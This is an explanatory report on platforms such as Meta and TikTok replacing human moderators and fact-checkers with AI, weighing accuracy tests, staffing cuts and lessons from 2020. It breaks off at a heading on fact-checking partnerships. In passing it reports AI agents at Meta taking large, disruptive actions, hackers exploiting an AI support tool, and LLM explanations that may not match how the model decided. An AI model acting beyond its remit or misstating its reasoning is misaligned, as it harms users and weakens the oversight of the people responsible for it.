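# Replacing human moderators and fact-checkers with AI: what is lost and how oversight could be kept

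## What have companies dismantled, and what took its place?

Content moderators decide which posts break a platform's rules and what to do about them, while fact-checkers find out whether public claims are true. After 2016 the large social media companies paid many thousands of people for this work. Many of the moderators worked for contractors, and the fact-checkers worked for news agencies and independent groups. Since 2022 the companies have dismissed many of these people or ended their contracts. AI models now do much of the moderation, and on some platforms volunteers, with growing help from AI, have taken over the fact-checking.

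Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built one of the largest of these operations. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025), criticism over the 2016 US election led the company to hire 40,000 moderators and become the world's leading funder of fact-checking organisations. It also spent $280 million on the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on difficult cases. The 40,000 probably included more than moderators. Chris Yiu of Meta told a UK Parliament committee in February 2025 that the company had 40,000 people working on "trust and safety", the industry's term for all work that keeps a platform safe, including engineering and policy.

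### The five steps of checking

A verification institution is a standing group of people with rules, records and a way to correct mistakes, whose job is to check claims or decisions. Its work has five steps:

1. Detecting: software or a user notices a post that may break a rule or make a false claim.
2. Reviewing: someone compares the post with the rule, or the claim with the evidence, and decides.
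3. Acting: the platform removes the post, shows it to fewer people, labels it, disables the account, or does nothing.
4. Hearing appeals: the person affected objects, and someone looks again.
5. Learning from mistakes: staff work out why a decision went wrong and change the rule, the training or the software.

This can produce two kinds of mistake: wrongful removals, which are actions against posts or accounts that broke no rule, and missed violations, which are posts that broke a rule but stayed up. The error-correction loop is the process by which people notice a wrong decision, reverse it and use it to prevent others. Appeals are one input to this loop, but they come mainly from people whose posts were removed. To learn how often the system errs overall, staff also need an audit sample, a random selection of decisions that people judge again from scratch.

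In content moderation, the reviewer handles the second step. Reviewers work from a written policy and from tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down and often cannot fully state, such as which emoji currently stands for which drug. Software took over much of the detecting and many of the easy decisions years ago, and AI is now taking over the reviewing. AI also has a limited role in appeals. The support assistant that Meta (2026) launched worldwide in March helps users see why a post was removed and what their options for appeal are.

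In a fact-checking partnership, a platform pays independent organisations under contract to rate the accuracy of posts, then acts on their ratings. Community Notes, which began at Twitter (now X), relies on users instead. Some propose short corrections to posts, and others, called raters, judge whether each proposed note is helpful. A note that reaches the status "Currently Rated Helpful" appears to everyone under the post. Automated accounts called AI note writers can also propose notes through X's public interface.

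### From classifiers to language models

Until recently, AI in moderation mostly meant classifiers, narrow models that each score posts for one type of violation. To build one, engineers collect a large set of posts that people have already labelled, for instance as showing a gun or not, and adjust the model until its scores match the labels. The platform then sets thresholds so that software removes posts with very high scores, ignores those with low scores and sends the uncertain ones in between to a reviewer. The classifier never processes the policy itself, so if the policy changes, say to allow guns in hunting videos, the engineers need new labels and have to retrain the model.

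In Wootton-Cane's *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, a TikTok moderator described errors in AI moderation. A model for finding guns flagged people making a gun shape with their fingers, and another for finding blood flagged stains on a wall.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text. A platform can give it a written rule, a post and perhaps the surrounding conversation, and ask it to decide whether the post breaks the rule and give reasons. A policy team can change the decisions by editing the rule, without labelling new examples. One model can cover hate speech, scams and drug sales in many languages. It can also use context that a single score leaves out. Because it takes in the whole post, it has a better chance of telling a post that quotes a slur to condemn it from one that uses the slur as abuse. The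 Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that older classifiers struggle with satire and changing language, and Meta expects LLMs to handle both better.

Meta's moderation LLMs still depend on people's labels, because Meta trained them partly on decisions that human reviewers had made. The reasons an LLM gives are also generated text, and may not describe how it reached the decision. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, warn that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

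### The cuts, from 2022 to 2026

The cuts began at Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. Within about a week he dismissed roughly half of its 7,500 employees. The company, by then renamed X, later told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that its trust and safety staff had fallen by about 30% worldwide between the takeover and May 2023, and the number of engineers working on safety by about 80%. Musk relied on Community Notes, which Twitter had been testing since 2021, and did not replace the lost staff with LLMs at that point.

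Meta followed on 7 January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and build its own version of Community Notes. Partnerships have survived elsewhere. In September 2026 the news agency AFP was still checking facts for Meta in Europe, Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, according to a disclosure in The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

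The January announcement also cut back automated moderation, so it was not simply a case of AI replacing people. Meta had used its filters to look for any policy violation. It would now limit them to illegal content and severe violations, and act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Platformer wrote that this change might matter more than the end of fact-checking, and the current and former employees who spoke to it expected more harmful speech as a result.

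Later that year, the Canadian contractor Telus laid off 2,062 content moderators in Barcelona after Meta ended its contract. They had moderated posts in Spanish, Catalan, French, Dutch, Hebrew and Portuguese, work Telus had done for Meta there since 2018. Telus attributed the layoffs to the lost contract, not AI. A minority union, FIST, has asked a court to annul them as retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay that varied with the language they worked in, and some had sued over the psychological toll. Lawyers for Meta and Telus responded that the grounds for the layoffs were economic, and the court had not ruled as of mid-September 2026, The Straits Times reported.

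TikTok's cuts in London led to a longer dispute. In June 2025 the company said it would add more than 500 jobs in the UK. On 22 August, seven days before a ballot on forming a union, it told its London trust and safety staff that their jobs were at risk. Foxglove, a non-profit that supports the workers, adds in its press release *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* that internal documents from May showed plans to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year, because some categories needed human judgement.

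TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026) reports that around 400 moderators lost their jobs before Christmas and that a tribunal claim has been brought on behalf of three of them. The number of moderators may be lower, because the news site DIGIT reports that TikTok told MPs about a third of the affected roles were in a team that did work such as labelling data for AI. TikTok calls the legal claims baseless and describes the layoffs as part of a global reorganisation.

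The House of Commons science and technology committee asked TikTok to show that users would be no worse off. Ali Law, a TikTok policy director, replied in November 2025 that the company's evidence pointed to faster and more effective moderation, but he did not supply the data or the risk assessment (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation*, 2025). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, recalled that TikTok had told MPs seven months earlier that it was accountable to Parliament. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences, and on this occasion TikTok did not give the MPs that explanation.

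The cuts continued in 2026. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, reports that TikTok cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, and made several rounds of cuts to its moderators in Singapore. It also reports that Meta ended a contract in Kenya in February, which left more than 1,000 data labellers without work.

In March Meta announced that over "the next few years" it would deploy more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those vendors. Meta employs thousands of contractors for this work and did not say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. Meta said people would still make the highest-risk and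 most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

By June 2026, LLMs had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review, the Financial Times reported, and Meta wanted the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the story disagree about when Meta reached the halfway mark. The Decoder gives 2025. *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), published by the Chinese portal 凤凰网 on 25 June, gives "this year" (2026) and attributes the account to four people with knowledge of the matter. The later date is more likely, because Meta was still describing "early tests" of the new systems in March 2026.

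The "half" is a share of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a reviewer, and software was already deciding many other cases without one. TikTok's figures measure the share of removed videos that were taken down by automated means, so they do not count videos that broke the rules and stayed up. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them by automated means. When TikTok answered the MPs in late 2025, it gave a figure of 86%.

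In November 2026 several Meta employees described the change to the Guardian, and one spoke of "skeleton teams". *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that teams at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) instead reports that some teams kept two-thirds or half, which would mean smaller cuts of a third or a half. An employee also described trying to contact certain teams about a problem and finding that they no longer existed. These accounts come from a handful of anonymous employees and include no total for the cuts. Meta's reply addressed accuracy, political bias and the right to appeal, but gave no staffing figures.

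### Project OT

Moderation was one part of a much larger plan. In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior managers met at his compound in Hawaii and drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation). AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise them. Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would shrink to "pods" of three to five. Reuters reconstructed the plan from internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that managers considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, with waves of layoffs in May and November.

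Only the first wave happened. Zuckerberg called off planning for the second on the night of 19 May. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and that week it moved 7,000 people into AI roles. Meta has confirmed the two waves and the 60% figure, but says the figure belonged to scenarios for certain teams and that it never meant to cut 60% of the company.

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) suggests disappointing AI and angry staff as causes. According to internal figures, changes to the code of Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, but new or improved features that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent on them rose 70%. In one of the incidents, in June, hackers used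 the new AI support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts.

The timing suggests that employees' anger mattered at least as much to the decision as the numbers did. Meta's chief technology officer posted the 220% and 36% figures in June, and Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not progressed as he had expected, both after the decision. Before 19 May, managers had warnings, including an April post about agents taking large, disruptive actions that people would be unlikely to take. They also faced a workforce in open revolt over expected layoffs and over software that recorded keystrokes to train AI. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, internal data had begun to show the shortfall by then, and some investors were questioning the spending.

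None of this stopped the replacement of reviewers. Project OT was about Meta's own employees, and the plan to use fewer contractors remained in place. Meta would not say which units the harshest scenarios covered. The productivity figures are about writing software, so they are weak evidence of how well an LLM judges a post.

### The case for replacing reviewers

The best argument for automating moderation is that it spares people from seeing material that can harm them. Reviewers watch killings, child sexual abuse and self-harm. A former Facebook moderator quoted by RMIT explained that they must watch each video to the end and determine exactly where it breaks the policy. Doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators at a single contractor with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Companies have tried less drastic remedies. Meta agreed to provide counselling as part of a US legal settlement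 in 2020. It also lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour, though a recent Australian study has questioned how well those techniques work.

Working conditions also limited how good human review could be. TikTok's London moderators sometimes had six seconds to decide on a video, according to Foxglove, and one told Wootton-Cane that her target had at one point been 1,200 videos a day. Tracking software penalised them for pausing. This is evidence against TikTok, as Foxglove argues, but it also helps the case for AI, because the fair comparison for an LLM is a tired person with six seconds to decide rather than a careful expert with plenty of time.

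Scale is another argument for automation, but it is much stronger for detecting videos that break the rules than for reviewing them, which is the step now moving from people to AI. TikTok removed 188 million videos in one quarter, or about two million a day. If each person reviewed 1,200 videos a day, about 1,700 people working seven days a week could look at every removed video once, which is a manageable number. But finding those videos means going through everything else that users upload, and no company could hire enough people for that.

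A company that reviews posts with AI can add computing capacity within hours when a war or disaster sets off a flood of posts, while a contractor has to recruit and train reviewers. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. If a platform had never employed a reviewer for a language, the alternative to AI was often no review at all. Software can also connect signals that look innocent separately. Meta gives the example of an account with a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, which together suggested a hijacking.

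Thousands of reviewers in different offices will interpret the same rule differently. One model with one policy text should vary less, which is the basis for the claim that AI moderation is more consistent. But when the model misapplies the rule, it does so everywhere at once.

Finally, AI review costs less than human review, and the Financial Times's sources put the saving at billions of dollars a year. Saving money is a legitimate aim, and cheaper review would let a platform examine posts that it would never have paid a person to check. Meta also claims that its LLMs make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations.

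Some people whose job is to criticise Meta support much of this. Aswad and colleagues list fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users, relief for reviewers and better moderation in neglected languages among the possible gains. Their support is conditional on published test results, regular audits and independent oversight. Meta paid to set up their Board, but that hardly explains these conditions.

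Moderators' own demands complicate the argument that AI should replace them because the work harms them. In Barcelona, some of the moderators sued over psychological damage, and their union now wants all of them rehired. The TikTok moderators who complained of headaches and exhaustion also asked for their jobs back. They wanted better conditions, which a company could provide without dismissing anyone. The argument also applies to only part of the work. It is a strong reason to let a model screen beheadings, but has little bearing on who should decide whether a sarcastic post about an election breaks a rule.

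### Stated and alleged motives

The companies give safety and quality as their reasons. Law told MPs that TikTok's changes were "solely designed" to make moderation faster and more effective. Critics offer other explanations, which differ from one set of cuts to the next.

Platformer reads Meta's January 2025 announcement, made two weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, as an attempt to please him. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and said that his threats had "probably" played a part. Zuckerberg's explanation was that the filters made too many mistakes and that the fact-checkers were politically biased. A Meta spokesman added that both left and right had complained about excessive removals. The complaint about mistakes was sound, as Platformer concedes. On bias, Alexios Mantzarlis, who had helped Meta set up the fact-checking partnerships, answered that fact-checkers flag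 the right more often because the right shares more misinformation. Politics and the error rate may both have influenced the decision, but the error rate alone does not easily explain its timing.

Insiders say Meta is moving moderation to LLMs to save money that would help pay for its investments in AI, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta denies this. The company plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and infrastructure in 2026, so billions saved on moderation would cover only a small part of the bill. Meta has acknowledged that cost-cutting was one aim of Project OT, so it is hard to accept that cost played no part in the change to moderation that same year. The claim about quality could still be true, since a company can save money and improve its results at once.

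Campaigners warned in an open letter published by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, that TikTok's cuts would put up to 30 million users at risk. The unions allege that the company wanted to stop its staff from organising. The notice and the ballot were seven days apart, which gives the allegation some support. But TikTok was also cutting similar teams in several other countries, and a British union ballot cannot explain those cuts.

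The dismissed workers also dispute that AI is taking their jobs. Julio Miguel Franco, one of the London moderators, says that TikTok wants to send the work to countries where people earn less. Wootton-Cane saw advertisements on TikTok's internal platform for moderators in Morocco. Law's letter credits the expected improvement to "AI, third parties and specialist teams". *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes the layoffs in Ireland and Spain as a mixture of automation and relocation. Some of the work that the companies present as passing to machines is therefore moving from London or Dublin to people elsewhere, and none of the published figures separates the two.

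The three cases stood as follows in late 2026.

| Case | Who judged before | Who judges now | Human step that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation (Meta, TikTok) | Classifiers in clear cases, reviewers in doubtful ones | Classifiers and, at Meta, LLMs, with fewer reviewers | Complex cases, appeals against disabled accounts and reports to police (Meta); review of what automation misses (TikTok) |
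| Fact-checking partnerships (Meta, United States) | Independent fact-checking organisations | Users who write and rate notes | Rating the notes |
| Community Notes (X) | Volunteers, who wrote and rated the notes | Raters, who judge notes by volunteers and by AI note writers | Rating, and part of the writing |

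## Does AI moderate posts as well as the people it replaces?

On average, the best LLMs now judge posts about as well as one contract reviewer, and they cost roughly 95% less per decision. Several reviewers voting together still do better. LLMs are much less reliable on hate speech, especially in languages that make up little of their training text. Meta says its models already outperform its reviewers, but it has published only headline results.

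### Meta's figures

In May 2025 Meta said that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station. A year later Meta made the broader claim that its LLMs, on average, make 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

These percentages are relative. Meta does not define "mistakes", but the wording suggests wrongful removals. If so, where reviewers wrongly removed 100 posts, the LLMs would wrongly remove 87. Where reviewers found 700 of 1,000 violations, the LLMs would find 770.

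The Decoder reported both figures in June 2026 and said the tests had taken place since March. In November a Meta spokesperson gave the Guardian the same two figures and attributed them to "the latest tests". But around June, Meta had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The November statement more likely reused the earlier result, though two models could score identically. If it did, the figures may partly describe a model that Meta no longer uses.

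In March, Meta published more specific results from what it called early tests. Its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, while the rate of mistakes fell by more than 60%. That is far better than the 13% average, so if the two results are comparable, the improvement on some other rules must be smaller than 13%, and the AI may do worse than people on some of them.

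The other results from March are mostly about detecting violations. Each day, the AI stopped 5,000 attempts to trick people into giving away their login details. No review team had caught any of these. User reports of impersonation fell by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities, and views of adverts with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. These changes benefit users, but software can check far more accounts and posts than people can, so it may find more violations without being any better at judging doubtful ones.

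Meta says its AI covers the languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurately it moderates posts in them. A model can process a post in Amharic or Tagalog and still make the wrong decision.

### What Meta has not published

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the testing in general terms. Before a model makes real decisions, staff compare its decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers. The model has to meet accuracy benchmarks and must consistently do better than the current methods. After launch, staff keep tracking its accuracy. Meta has left out the details that an outsider would need to check the results:

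- The test set. Meta has not said how many posts it used or how it chose them. A model will score better on obvious scams than on posts that users have argued about.
- Who decided the right answers. If the most experienced reviewers did, the people whom the LLMs beat were presumably ordinary reviewers working at normal speed. That is a fair comparison with what Meta is replacing, but it says little about how good human review could be.
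- Results by language and by rule.
- How appeals count. If Meta counts a wrongful removal only when an appeal succeeds, its error rate will fall whenever appealing becomes harder.

According to heise online, the human decisions used to train the LLMs included rulings on appeals. These appeals probably involve many wrongful removals but few missed violations. If Meta drew its test posts from the same source, the test would also include few missed violations.

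The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, want the published test results to show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Some employees have complained that Meta has too few measures of the models' performance, but the company disputes this.

### What an average can hide

An invented example shows why results should be broken down by language and rule. Suppose human reviewers decide a million cases and get 10% wrong, whatever the language or subject. An LLM deciding the same cases gets 8.5% wrong on 98% of them and 18.5% wrong on the other 2%, perhaps posts in one small language or political satire. Total errors fall from 100,000 to 87,000, but errors in the smaller group rise from 2,000 to 3,700.

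| | Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | LLM's mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most posts | 980,000 | 98,000 | 83,300 | 15% fewer |
| The other 2% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 3,700 | 85% more |
| All posts | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 | 13% fewer |

The overall error rate is 0.98 × 8.5% + 0.02 × 18.5% = 8.7%, which is 13% below the reviewers' 10%. The company could truthfully announce 13% fewer mistakes, while people in the small group would face nearly twice as many as before.

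An average of 13% fewer mistakes could hide a much worse failure on a small enough group. If the LLM got every one of the 20,000 posts wrong but only about 6.8% of the rest, it would still make 87,000 mistakes in total. Nothing suggests that Meta's models fail this badly anywhere.

### Reports from employees and users

The employees who spoke to the Guardian described this kind of pattern. According to Harrison Dupré, they said the AI struggles with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often takes down posts that broke no rule. They also said users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. One added that even people who know someone at Meta have difficulty reaching anyone who can help with a nuanced case. An insider quoted by the Financial Times in June also said the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts.

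Meta cited the 13% and 10% figures in its reply to the Guardian. It also said that users can appeal, that the same rules apply to everyone, and that claims of politically motivated enforcement are baseless.

The employees and Meta could both be right. Staff who handle complaints see the system's failures but rarely its successes, and people whose colleagues lost their jobs to it have reason to dislike it, so their accounts cannot establish how common the mistakes are. But Meta answered a complaint about nuance and languages with an overall average. Accuracy figures for a few languages would have addressed the complaint directly.

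Outside groups have also noticed more restrictions on accounts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story, says monitors saw these restrictions surge around political events in Brazil, the EU, Turkey and the United States. One group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month.

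This is weak evidence about AI. More people may have reported takedowns to the group as it became better known, some of the accounts may have broken the rules, and Meta announced the wider use of its new systems only in March. The rise is still large, and Meta could help explain it by publishing how many of these decisions an LLM made.

### Tests by other companies

Researchers usually score moderation with three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, so wrongful removals lower it. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged, so missed violations lower it. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

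Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) report the clearest win for people in *AI vs. Human Moderators*. They work for Zefr, which helps advertisers keep their adverts away from unsuitable videos. They had professional reviewers and AI models judge whether 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, about a third of them in English, contained drugs, death and conflict, or children's content. The reviewers scored an F1 of 0.98, while the best models, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, scored 0.91.

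Human review of the whole set cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, while the two Gemini models cost $28 and $56. Gemini 2.0 Flash also missed slightly fewer of the risky videos than the human reviewers did, but 16% of the videos it flagged were harmless, compared with 2% for the reviewers.

Many of the models' mistakes came from reacting to single words. All of them flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. Two flagged a lawn-care company's video because its title was "grass dealer". Human reviewers also made mistakes. One passed a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which every model correctly flagged.

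The test probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because their score came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of their work. Agreeing with a colleague's decision is easier than reaching the same one independently. The models are also old, and deciding where an advert may appear is different from deciding whether a post should stay up.

A newer test at Pinterest produced a much closer result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with one trained reviewer from an outsourcing firm, using posts from two unnamed policy areas for which policy experts had settled the right answers. This is close to the comparison that matters for Meta, whose reviewers also mostly worked for contractors. The table shows the difference between each model's F1 and the reviewer's,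 in percentage points.

| Who judged | Policy area A | Policy area B |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, majority vote | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Three LLM decisions, majority vote | −1.8 | −0.6 |

Results depended heavily on the model and its instructions. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than the single reviewer in area A once it had the complete policy. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged fewer posts there than the reviewer did, but its recall was 14 points lower. Changing models could therefore change both the kinds of mistakes a company makes and how many it makes.

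The three reviewers did best in both areas. Asking three people instead of one can correct many individual errors, but it triples the cost of each decision. LLM labels cost Pinterest about 95% less than human ones, so a platform could buy many LLM votes for the price of one human vote. But in area A, three LLM votes still scored about five points below three human ones.

Pinterest reported these results about its own system and keeps the underlying scores confidential, which matters because a four-point gap would mean something different at an F1 of 0.95 than at 0.60. Pinterest also uses the labels only to measure how much rule-breaking content users see, so a wrong label distorts that measurement. On Facebook, a wrong label can lead to someone losing their account.

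### Why rare violations make the job harder

More than half of the videos in the Zefr test were risky. On a real platform, the great majority of posts break no rule, so even a tiny error rate on those posts produces many wrongful removals.

Dobi and colleagues work through a case in which one post in a thousand breaks a rule, so a million posts include 1,000 violations. A model with 90% recall finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000 posts, that adds 999 posts that broke no rule. The model classifies about 99.9% of all posts correctly, yet more than half of the posts it flags broke no rule.

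In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), based mainly at German research institutes, tested newer models under these conditions. They used 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Two researchers judged each post by Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 27 of the posts (2.7%) broke a rule.

Gemini 3.5 found 18 of the 27 violations but also flagged about 15 innocent posts, for an F1 of 0.60. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41, and fewer than a third of its flags were correct. Bluesky's existing moderation, which combines software and human moderators, took no action against innocent posts in this sample but caught about three of the violations, for an F1 of 0.22.

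Majumdar and colleagues conclude that LLMs can substantially outperform the existing system. The LLMs clearly missed fewer violations, but whether they are better overall depends on how much worse it is to remove an innocent post than to leave up a bad one. F1 gives the two errors similar weight. Someone who cares mainly about free expression could reasonably prefer Bluesky's three correct decisions to Gemini's 18 correct and 15 wrong ones. The sample is also small enough that each violation changes recall by almost four percentage points. The team did not score human moderators separately.

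The models Meta is introducing have an easier task in one respect, because they largely replace reviewers, who mostly saw posts that software or users had already flagged. Majumdar and colleagues also tested models on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations. The researchers judged that 84% of these did break a rule. Every leading model scored 0.92 on them, but a system that called every post a violation would have scored 0.91. A high score on posts that are mostly violations is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise the ones that break no rule.

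Giving the models detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%, which supports the claim that a policy team can steer an LLM by editing its instructions. But Bluesky's policy is only about 3,000 words long, while Meta's is more than 26,000. When the researchers asked two of the models to cite the rules behind their decisions, each cited only about half of the 177 rules.

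Gemini cost about one cent a post, which is cheap compared with a person but expensive for every post on a large platform. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, explains that platforms usually check everything with smaller, faster models and save LLMs for the doubtful cases. Violations that the smaller models miss therefore never reach the LLM.

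### Hate speech and smaller languages

The largest independent test gives the least encouraging result for AI. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used 540,000 tweets in eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, from a single day in September 2022, shortly before Musk bought Twitter. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet by Twitter's definition of hate speech. The study then tested older classifiers and GPT-5.1, which received no examples to learn from.

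None of the systems could be trusted to remove hate speech without human review. They could catch most of it only by also flagging large numbers of innocent tweets. GPT-5.1, for example, reached high recall only with very low precision. Results were particularly poor in non-European languages. They were also worse in English than in several other European languages, which is surprising because English has by far the most training text.

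The classifiers had most difficulty separating hate speech from insults and swearing that did not target a protected group. They also confused tweets that quoted hate with tweets that expressed it. LLMs should be better at telling quotation from expression, but GPT-5.1's low precision suggests that the problem remains.

People also find these judgements hard. In one part of the analysis, at least one of the three native speakers called 423 tweets hateful, but all three agreed on only 103 of them. When trained people disagree this often, no system can score very highly, because the right answer is partly a matter of opinion.

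Moderation with human reviewers was not a success on Twitter either. About 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted. Twitter removed hate speech only slightly more often than other tweets, while it removed scams and adult content far more often. Tonneau and colleagues blame a shortage of reviewers and the way Twitter used them. An LLM could therefore make many mistakes and still remove more hate speech than Twitter did, but it would also remove many more legitimate posts.

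The researchers favour combining classifiers with human reviewers. The classifiers were good at ranking tweets, and about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they scored highest. Reviewers could check that small group and decide what to do with each tweet. Under cautious assumptions, cutting users' exposure to hate speech in English by 80% this way would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The number of moderators needed varies widely by language. About 1,000 could greatly reduce exposure in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many.

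Many languages have little data for testing AI moderation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including AfriHate, a collection of posts in fifteen African languages that native speakers labelled. Models' performance on AfriHate depended heavily on the language. The review also notes that people in multilingual societies often mix languages in one post or write one language in the script of another, and that most safety tests omit such posts. A company's AI can therefore fail on posts that combine Hindi and English even if it supports both languages.

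Researchers sometimes use LLMs to write the tests for these languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. LLMs wrote 19,802 of its test posts, and native speakers checked a sample of 400. The LLM-written posts included slang that the researchers' templates had missed, but they handled cultural nuance poorly and contained some unnatural sentences. A model that does well on LLM-written posts may do worse on posts written by people in Manila or Hanoi.

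The way a developer trains a model can also make it err mostly in one direction. Kath and colleagues describe research in which some older LLMs consistently flagged too few posts as abusive, while others, trained to be cautious, consistently flagged too many. The pattern held across several sets of posts and wordings of the instructions. Meta's change from Gemini to Muse Spark could therefore have changed which users are harmed by moderation mistakes, even if the average error rate stayed the same.

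### What happened when reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their reviewers home. Many could not do the work there because of privacy rules and the disturbing material, so both companies relied more on automation.

YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little. It let software take down videos that a person would normally have checked first, and acknowledged that this would be less accurate. Its transparency reports show the effect. The first quarter was mostly normal, since reviewers went home only in mid-March.

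| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Users appealed about 3% of video removals in both periods, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. This is strong evidence that wrongful removals became more common. It does not show the overall error rate, because nobody rechecked the other 97% of removed videos.

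YouTube had expected this. It assigned extra staff to appeals and mostly did not issue strikes (penalties that can close a channel) for videos no person had reviewed. In September it said it was bringing back more human moderators. Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the third quarter.

At Facebook, by contrast, action against hate speech rose from 9.6 million posts in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second, according to its enforcement reports, partly because the company extended its automated detection to more languages. But enforcement fell sharply where the company depended heavily on human reviewers. The number of suicide and self-injury posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook and from about 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram. Action on child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram fell by about half.

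Facebook said that people reviewed much of this material and their decisions helped its software find copies of the same images. When the reviewers stopped, the software had fewer examples to match. As some reviewers returned in the third quarter, Instagram's figure for suicide and self-injury posts rose back to about 1.3 million.

The number of reinstated posts is a poor measure of Facebook's accuracy in those months. With so few reviewers, Facebook often could not offer an appeal and only let users record that they disagreed. The number may therefore be low even if many posts were removed by mistake.

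The events of 2020 are a poor guide to how accurate AI moderation is now. The classifiers used then scored each post but could not take in the policy or much of the context, so human reviewers decided the posts with uncertain, middling scores. Without those reviewers, the companies had to move the removal threshold one way or the other, and YouTube chose to remove more. An LLM can decide many of those uncertain cases correctly. The companies also had only days to prepare in 2020, while Meta has been testing its replacements for months.

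However, GPT-5.1's results on hate speech show that the choice between the two kinds of mistake remains. The companies' intentions have changed more. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the emergency automation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Six years later, the group published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

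## What did the fact-checking partnerships do, and does their replacement do it?

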